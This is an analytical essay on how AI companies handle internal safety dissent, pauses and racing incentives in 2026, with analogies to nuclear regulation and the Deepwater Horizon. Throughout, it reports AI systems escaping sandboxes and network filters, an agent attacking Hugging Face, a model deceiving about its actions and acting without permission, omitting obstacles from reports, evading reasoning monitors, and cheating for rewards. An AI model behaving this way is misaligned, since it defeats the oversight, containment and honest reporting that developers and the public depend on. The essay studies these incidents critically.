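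Robinson objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its faults in use and improving the safeguards. He argued that trial and error guarantees some errors, and that these errors become more dangerous as models grow more capable. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI strengthened its security, but a model in training later got around the limits on its internet access. A monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, as it should have. He also cited Anthropic's admission that it had accidentally disabled some of its own safeguards.

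Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that the former employee wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and busy airports, which he said have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". With these layers, one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. They work best when they fail for different reasons. If one overworked team maintains three safeguards, its overwork could cause all three to fail.

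Nuclear methods are harder to copy in AI. Nuclear engineers can calculate how quickly a reactor heats up when a pump fails, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a model will behave. A plant can also run for decades on the same basic design, while AI companies replace their models several times a year. Robinson's worry is no less reasonable despite these differences, because a developer who can't predict how a system will fail has more need of backup.

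Robinson's point about culture also fits the decision rule. Where people routinely stop to check, an employee who asks for another week of testing loses little, so C is low. She may also think less of herself if she doesn't ask, so I is high. On a team proud of its speed, the same request could make her look timid or disloyal.

According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures could fix the faults Robinson listed, but he would probably answer that a company in a hurry will produce new ones.

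### A process that has to produce an answer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear plants, has a formal process for staff who think the agency has made a mistake. An employee files a Differing Professional Opinion, which typically goes through these steps:

1. She discusses the disagreement with her supervisor. If that doesn't resolve it, she describes the agency's position, her own view and the possible consequences in a written submission.
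2. The programme's manager checks that the submission qualifies and sends it to the head of the responsible office.
3. The head of the office appoints a panel, usually of three people who did not work on the disputed decision. The employee can propose candidates for one of the places.
4. The panel meets her, agrees on a written summary of her concerns, examines the evidence and reports its conclusions.
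5. The head of the office gives her a written decision with reasons.
6. If she disagrees, she can appeal to a more senior official, in most cases the agency's top career manager.

The nuclear panel has to examine whether a decision was right, whereas Compliance at OpenAI may close a safety concern once it finds that the right people made the decision. Having to examine the decision itself raises p, and the written reasons may also matter to an employee who mainly wants the agency to record her view. But the nuclear process doesn't automatically suspend the decision she is challenging.

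Michael Peck had been the agency's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. In 2013 he filed a Differing Professional Opinion arguing that new information about nearby earthquake faults put the plant outside the terms of its licence. He thought it should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand the shaking. A panel examined and rejected his argument, the agency turned down his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running. Peck got a serious answer from people who had to explain their decision, which is more than Leike appears to have had. We can't tell from the rejection alone whether the process worked badly or Peck was wrong.

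Staff file only a handful of these opinions in a typical year, perhaps because they settle most disagreements informally or because they expect to be punished for filing. The agency's own 2018 study of reprisals gives some support to the second explanation. Some staff who had formally disagreed believed that managers had punished them, for instance with worse performance ratings or by excluding them from work activities. A manager might have had other reasons for a low rating, but colleagues who hear such stories may decide not to file, whether or not the stories are accurate.

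Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a channel of this kind for her government AGI project and stresses that it should resolve concerns as well as receive them. A surrogate would argue the objector's case so that the objector could stay anonymous, which would lower C. On a team of five, though, everyone may be able to guess who noticed the problem.

### Who can stop the work

In some industries any worker may halt a task that looks dangerous. Oil companies call this stop-work authority. A worker who uses it is almost certain to get a short delay, because they don't have to persuade anyone first.

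Crew members on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had the authority to stop work. In April 2010, an explosion on the rig killed 11 of them and began an enormous oil spill. A few weeks earlier, the rig's owner, Transocean, had commissioned a survey of the crew. The presidential commission on the disaster reported that 46% of those surveyed thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Yet the surveyors had judged the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management. Fear doesn't fully explain why nobody stopped the work in time. The crew and BP's representatives on the rig had misread a pressure test that should have warned them, and people don't use their authority to stop work if they think everything is fine.

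Few AI employees have the power to stop a release. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he appoints decides, and the board can reverse the decision. An employee who evaluates a model can give evidence to all of them but can't block its release. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting technical staff as well as leaders trigger an emergency pause.

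A company that lets staff pause training runs has to accept false alarms. Suppose pausing a run for a day costs $5 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the danger is real. The pause is worth it if the chance of real danger is above one in 2,000, so nearly all justified pauses could turn out to be unnecessary. An employee who expects to be penalised for each false alarm will wait until the danger seems much more likely than that. Managers can reduce the penalty employees expect by praising the first person who stops a run unnecessarily.

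### What happens to the objector

Employees learn which objections are safe to raise partly by watching what happens to colleagues who raise them. Before OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not protecting its secrets well enough from foreign spies. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* quotes him as saying that he "got an official HR warning" for it. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. But if his account of the warning is correct, his colleagues had reason to hesitate before writing to the board.

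Rules about publishing also affect what employees can say. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving in October 2024. A researcher who can't publish her findings has one less way to persuade outsiders, which lowers p, and one less way to put her view on record, which lowers E. Companies have legitimate reasons to review papers, though, since some results would help people misuse a model.

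By September 2026, OpenAI's staff could speak bluntly in public. Mikita Balesni wrote that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that the company allowed him to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Three weeks later OpenAI had fired both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information.

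OpenAI said that it had not fired the three for speaking out. In support of this, Leo Gao and Aidan McLaughlin had criticised the company publicly in the spring and still worked there in July. But Wang's account would worry employees who have made minor mistakes with email. She said OpenAI told her it had fired her for accessing an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

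In their letter, the researchers complained of "fear and unclear rules". They wrote that board members and executives had supported Balesni's work with outsiders, and that OpenAI was still writing some of its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If that is right, an employee could not have lowered C just by reading the rules or getting a senior person's approval.

A company can also lose its critics without openly punishing anyone. Suppose 40 of 100 junior staff often object to plans and the other 60 rarely do. Managers find the objectors tiring and promote 10% of them, compared with 20% of the others. Four objectors and 12 others move up, so objectors make up 25% of those promoted. After a second round at the same rates, they make up about 14%. Each manager could honestly say that he had promoted the people who were easiest to work with. Juniors who still object would then have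 fewer people above them who had ever done the same.

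## Why people with authority slow or stop work

Some of the people who win those promotions will eventually decide whether to halt a training run or hold back a release. In the rule pB + E + I > C, a chief executive's p is close to 1 if the outcome is what her own company does, but it may be far lower if the outcome is whether anyone builds the dangerous model, because a rival could still build it.

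The consequences of halting work are different for a company's leader than for an employee. Suppose she owns 1% of the company and a two-week halt lowers its value by $1 billion. She loses $10 million and has to justify the other $990 million in losses to investors and to staff who hold shares. They may try to replace her with someone who would have kept going. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. A pause can help reassure governments but make it harder to convince investors.

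### When stopping alone is worse than racing

In July Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. An invented example shows why. Two equally matched companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause for six months. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both pause, 8% if only one does and 10% if neither does. Each company's leaders count a catastrophe as a loss of $100 billion. The table gives A's profit minus its expected loss from a catastrophe, in billions of dollars. B's figures are the same with the names swapped.

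| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 8 − 2 = **6** | 3 − 8 = **−5** |
| **A races** | 15 − 8 = **7** | 10 − 10 = **0** |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 0, when both could have had 6.

If B races, pausing costs A $7 billion in profit and lowers the chance of catastrophe by only two points, which is worth $2 billion to A. Pausing alone would make sense if it lowered the chance by more than seven points, as it might if A were far ahead and B had been copying it. It would also make sense if A's leaders counted a catastrophe as a loss of more than $350 billion, and anyone who cares about all of humanity should count extinction as far worse than that. So an executive who takes extinction seriously and still races either thinks that stopping alone would barely reduce the danger, or would increase it, or is putting her company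 first.

Suppose both companies sign an agreement that fines either of them $2 billion for racing. If A is sure that B will pause, A should pause too, because it gets 6 by pausing and 5 by racing. If A thinks B will cheat, it still does better by racing. A should pause only if it is more than 75% confident that B will. Inspectors who can check whether B has stopped training make it easier for A to be that confident. A fine of $6 billion would make pausing the better choice whatever B did.

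Companies that make such an agreement privately may break antitrust law. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, argues that they avoid this problem if they are responding to a law or a lawsuit. He also suggests a method that needs no agreement. After OpenAI held back a model in September, he wanted Anthropic to release no new top-level model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. Each company can see what the other releases, so either could respond quickly if the other broke the pause. But because they can't see what the other is training, a company could use the pause to build a lead.

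### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes similar commitments by other companies to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before they can put protections in place.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February and dropped the promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

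The case for the change follows from the table. A company that keeps an unconditional promise while its rival races ends up with −5 and makes the world barely safer. If the more careful company stops, the less careful one also gets to decide how to test and release the most advanced models. And if Anthropic's leaders had concluded that they would not keep the old promise in a close race, withdrawing it was more honest than breaking it later.

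The case against the new policy is that it no longer requires a pause in a close race, where the old promise mattered most. Anthropic judges the size of its own lead and profits from finding it too small to require a pause. If CA23's estimate that the company will have less than a month of lead to use is right, it may never have to pause under this condition. The old promise was also firm enough to give rivals a commitment they could match.

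The change matters to employees too. Under California's SB 53, an Anthropic employee might have been able to report a failure to pause as a breach of the company's published framework. She probably can't under version 3 of the framework if a competitor is close behind.

Anthropic still showed some restraint after dropping the promise. It suspended some of its training that August, despite its close race with OpenAI. But the suspension lasted weeks and covered only certain training environments, so it set the company back much less than halting development would have.

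### The pauses of August and September 2026

A company may slow or stop work for safety reasons, because its model could do harm, or for security reasons, because its defences may fail to contain the model or keep intruders out. It may also do so for legal reasons, if a law or an official requires it, or for reputational reasons, if customers, investors or the public would think less of it for going ahead. Government intervention is the easiest reason to identify. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad rollout of GPT-5.6, and a similar directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

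OpenAI's August pause is harder to classify. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest danger level in its safety framework, in Astra, a then-unreleased model. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

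OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments that added urgency: the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. Yet the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). These statements are compatible if the attack showed that OpenAI's defences were weak and Astra's test results triggered the company's own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Safety and security reasons overlap because the danger was that a model with exceptional hacking skills would break out of a weak test environment.

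OpenAI also had legal and political reasons to act. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* links parts of its safety rules to obligations under Californian and European law, so ignoring those rules could have had legal consequences. US lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Sam Altman's explanation was closer to an identity-based reason. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), he wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety work. Keeping a promise can also help a company's reputation, so his explanation doesn't rule out a more self-interested motive.

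Help Net Security reports that meeting the new security standards introduced with the pause caused significant costs and delays to research, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. One of the new rules puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch, by contrast, were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

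Anthropic stopped some work after its own accidents. The Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got out of badly configured tests and reached real systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

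Anthropic probably stopped the tests mainly for security, since outside testers' faulty set-ups had let the models out. It had not concluded that Claude was too dangerous to build. Stopping also reduced its legal risk, because a company could face lawsuits or investigations if its model breaks into a stranger's computers. Alabama had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack the week before OpenAI released Astra, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

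An unreleased model isn't always evidence of restraint. In mid-August Anthropic said it had no plans to release an internal model it called Model 2. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

OpenAI paused again in September. On 20 September, an AI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during training found a gap in the network filters and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for others.

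This pause was mainly about security. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and the escape proved this wrong. But OpenAI also said it would never resume training the model involved, even though the rewards already penalised this behaviour. That suggests it was worried about what the model had learned as well as the filters. ChatGPT stayed online, so the pause delayed future products without interrupting current sales. On 17 November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that training had only recently resumed, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access.

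### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In passages that Zvi quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She also said it was more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

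Altman put the decision in the "normal course" category and said the model would not have been good for users. That fits Jain's explanation, because customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work. A company that cared only about sales might also have held the model back. The decision would be better evidence of a safety motive if GPT-6.1 Astra had been excellent for customers but dangerous to everyone else.

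On about the same day, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approved its safeguards. OpenAI had presumably made its decision before then, so his motion probably didn't cause it, though the company already faced other legal pressure.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised prices 20% below GPT-6 Astra's and a higher score than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Anthropic's stock market listing was two days away, and Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

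Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI seems to have used the extra time to return roughly to the standard of the model it had released in early September.

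The day after the release, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now required a safety review before a model moved from one stage of development to the next, and that its new requirements slowed releases. This is real restraint if the reviews can block a model, and their value will be clearer when one blocks a model that customers would have wanted.

### Amodei's essays and the response

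Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) quotes his central claim, "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and his assurance that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) lists the three steps he proposed: independent evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

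The payoff table helps explain why a company might start by admitting evaluators. The company gives up little if rivals don't follow, and any later promise to slow down becomes easier to check. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it could lose its position.

Altman agreed with Amodei and pledged to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Evan Hubinger wrote the same day that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Florida's attorney general later argued that if Altman meant what he had said about slowing down, he could join the state's request to the court. OpenAI answered that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies.

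Wiblin points to a different inconsistency. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Yet Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal bill that would have made it hard for the government to stop a company from doing this recklessly. Only the Commerce Secretary could have requested an order to halt training, and only from a single court in Washington. The Secretary would have had to prove that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would have expired after 45 days. Wiblin also thinks the draft was meant to take away the states' power to halt a dangerous model.

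Wiblin accepts that Anthropic had reason to fear giving wide discretion to a hostile administration. After heavy criticism, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the bill better. Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws, but Wiblin says the changes still would not let states halt training themselves.

Zvi's review of Amodei's second essay on the subject discusses Amodei's request that recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. If this works as Amodei says, competition for staff can make a company more careful without any agreement with its rivals.

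OpenAI's leaders have also moved towards joint limits. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports combining collective action by companies with government measures that change their incentives. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits" on progress, which would depend on how well companies understand their models' behaviour. A common limit would address the dilemma in the table if someone could enforce it.

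### Does staff dissent cause restraint?

Wiblin argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that holding AI companies to account has achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort. He credits both the companies' fear of losing staff and the many people in them who want to do the right thing. If he is right about the fear, an executive's C includes the people she would lose by pressing ahead, and each objection raises C.

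Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training partly in response to employees' concerns and the July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The order of events doesn't show whether this explanation is correct.

| Company decision | Incident or test result beforehand | Staff action beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking results | The July letter |
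| Anthropic's August suspension | Claude's escapes from cybersecurity tests | The July letter |
| Amodei's first essay | The summer's escapes | Jacob Coxon's resignation |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent's escape to the live internet | Coxon's resignation and the departures announced after it |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | Researchers' concerns during testing |

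Every decision came after an incident or a bad test result, and after some kind of staff action. The incidents may have caused both the staff action and the decisions. The Hugging Face attack alarmed researchers and executives, so it could have led to the letter and the August pause independently. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the attack had started a broader shift in thinking at the labs, and includes another comment that there was a lot of real concern among researchers.

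The details suggest that the incidents were the main cause. In September OpenAI made closing a security gap and retesting the system conditions for resuming, and both follow directly from the escape. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) dates Coxon's resignation to 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay appeared. But Anthropic had already called on 31 August for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Pachocki had made a similar appeal on 3 September. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published his essay or how strongly he worded it, but Coxon can't have given the companies the idea.

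Comparing the two companies also suggests that staff pressure was not the main cause of restraint. A much larger share of Anthropic's employees than of OpenAI's signed the July letter on its first day, but OpenAI, which had suffered the worse accident, slowed down first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip". Two companies are a very small sample, though, and signatures on a letter that both employers endorsed are a poor measure of staff pressure.

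Staff pressure could still have made a pause more likely. Suppose OpenAI had a 70% chance of pausing after the attack if its staff kept quiet, and an 80% chance if they spoke up. Given that it paused, the chance that the pause depended on the staff would be one in eight. Nobody knows the real figures, and OpenAI's executives may not know what they would have done if the staff had kept quiet.

Employees' influence is clearest in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers tested the model and reported what they found, and OpenAI cancelled the release without anyone having to resign or sign anything. Speaking up in the ordinary way worked on people who had good commercial reasons to listen. OpenAI has since proposed guidelines that would let staff speak up before training begins. As Zvi summarises them, the guidelines call for written dissents, in which staff imagine how a run might go wrong, and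 for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Zvi would also like the board and technical staff to have a veto.

Companies have yielded to demands more often when they had little to lose. OpenAI dropped its exit agreements in 2024, and Google gave up one military contract in 2018. Both companies made deals with the Pentagon in 2026 despite their employees' joint letter. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October, during a public argument about safety, which is hard to explain if fear of losing staff governs its decisions. It may be much more afraid of losing the people who make its models more capable.

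The largest demand came on 24 November, when Axios published a report based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes disagreements over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. The sources feared that models were learning to cheat for rewards and hide their reasoning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that the most advanced models had become difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted training to stop.

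Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised to stop work. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which supports Anthropic's point about internal models. That point also means that refusing to release a model won't satisfy the employees who worry most. They want their executives to give up the training itself, and under the payoff table an executive has little reason to do that alone. But the report reached people who could change the payoffs, including Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who said that Americans deserved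 to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm.
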